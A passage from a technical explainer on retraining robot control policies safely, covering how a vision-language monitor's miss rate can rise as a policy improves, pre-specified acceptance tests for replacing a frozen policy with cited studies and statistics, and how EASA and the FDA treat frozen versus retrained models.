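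Their remedy is to collect new calibration data under each policy and to keep each update small enough that the possible growth in error stays within a set limit. This requires a bound on how much a change in the policy can alter its trajectories. That bound would be hard to obtain for a neural network retrained on new corrections, so the jar arm's team should collect new successes and recalculate the threshold before relying on the detector again.

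### How a monitor can miss more as the policy improves

Even the share of failures that a monitor misses can change when the policy does. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm place a cube in a tray while a vision-language model judged each result from a camera image. They improved the arm's controller using the simulator's record of what had really happened, so training did not reward fooling the judge. They then looked at rollouts that ended with the arm still holding the cube above the tray floor:

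| | Untrained controller | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Rollouts that ended with the cube still held | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of these failures that the judge missed | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Missed failures of this kind, as a share of all rollouts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The camera was low, so the tray's rim could hide the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge missed 148 of 160 failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with it above. After training, a larger share of the remaining failures were below the rim, so the judge's miss rate rose. The trained system still had far fewer undetected failures overall, but a team that multiplied the new failure rate by the old miss rate would expect undetected failures in about 0.5% of rollouts. The true figure was 0.9%.

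The experiment covers one simulated setting and a scripted controller with a few adjustable parameters. When Guan and colleagues refitted the controller without selecting successful runs, the miss rate still rose about half as much, so the effect may be smaller with other training methods.

The jar arm's limiter could have the same problem. In the earlier example, half of the policy's dangerous movements involved dark sleeves, the only thing the scanner ever missed. Suppose retraining removes all the others. The policy then makes half as many dangerous movements, but the limiter fails on 10% of them instead of 5%, so the arm still hits five people per million rollouts.

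### Replacing the frozen policy

A retrained policy should replace the incumbent only after passing a test that the team has specified in advance. Robo-COP's trial period lasts up to 25 rollouts in normal work, or 10 on real robots. It adopts the candidate only if:

- overall success is no more than 10 percentage points below the incumbent's recent rate
- no skill added by an earlier update has fallen by more than 10 points, among those with enough data to check
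- a language model reviewing the records confirms that the candidate improved the skills it was trained for

In simulation, Robo-COP rejected 5 of 12 candidate policies. Its average success rate on ten tasks was 73.8%, compared with 65.8% for a version that deployed every retrained policy and 64.8% for one that never retrained. On a real robot, one candidate failed several trial rollouts, and Robo-COP went back to the old policy. Success in later tests was 40%, the same as the baseline that never retrained. On another task, the robot succeeded in 4 of 20 tests after a forced update that skipped the trial, compared with 8 of 20 without the update, a difference that could easily be chance.

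This rule's weakness is that its margins apply to observed rates from short trials. If the incumbent's true success rate is 70% and the candidate's is 50%, the candidate still passes the check on overall success 21% of the time with 25 rollouts and 38% of the time with 10. The other two checks will catch some of these candidates.

Kimiaei, Khalili-Amirabadi and Jalaeian-Farimani (2026), in *A particle swarm optimization with a reduced-subspace trust-region safeguard*, use a stricter rule. Their controller is not an imitation policy. It follows a fixed procedure for inserting a peg into a socket, and an optimiser tunes its 14 parameters in simulation. They freeze each candidate and run it and the reference controller on the same 512 new scenarios in each of two sets of conditions. In both sets, exact upper bounds must show that:

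- the candidate fails where the reference succeeds in at most 3% of scenarios
- each controller breaks the limits on force and movement in at most 5%

The candidate must also have a lower average cost, which combines time, effort and failures. If any test fails, the reference stays in use.

The first bound detects losses that an average can mask, such as when a candidate gains 20 successes and loses 15 others. The bounds are very cautious, because each allows an error probability of 0.05/256, or about 0.02%. By my calculation, the candidate can lose at most three successes in 512 scenarios, compared with eight at an ordinary 5% error probability. This caution is useful when updates are frequent. If a team tests a candidate every week and each one is just bad enough to deserve rejection, the chance of adopting at least one within a year is about 1% at the 0.02% level, compared with 93% at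 the 5% level.

Seven of the eight optimisation runs produced a candidate that passed. The eighth produced none worth testing, so the reference controller should have stayed in use, but the software ran a different controller by mistake. Kimiaei and colleagues later corrected the results. A team should therefore test its fallback too. After rejecting a candidate, it should also restore the old settings and memory along with the old weights. Robo-COP's notes, for example, can accumulate advice against using the policy while it tries out a candidate, so after a rejection it marks that advice as unverified for the restored policy.

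For the jar arm, the rule could be:

1. Before training a candidate, write down the tests, the limits and the number of attempts allowed.
2. Freeze the candidate with all its settings, and keep a complete working copy of the incumbent.
3. Run both policies from the same 1,800 newly drawn starting situations.
4. Accept the candidate only if the upper bound on its drops is at most 15 per 1,000, the bound on deliveries that only the incumbent completes is within an agreed limit, and the limiter works in the situations where the candidate goes wrong.
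5. If any of these tests fails, keep the incumbent.
6. If they all pass, recalculate the alarm thresholds and start the candidate at stage 1 of the staged release.

An incumbent policy that has completed all four stages has 30 million rollouts behind it, while its successor starts with almost none. Saving two jars per 1,000 may not justify losing that evidence about how often people get hit. Holding small improvements and releasing them together would often make sense.

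### How regulators treat frozen models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that learn before approval and are then frozen, but not models that continue learning in service. This restriction makes the evidence easier to interpret, but a developer who retrains a model must show again that the changed system is acceptable.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices plan for retraining. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may still need one. In effect, the agency approves a rule for replacing the frozen model along with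 the model itself. Its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices first appeared in December 2024.
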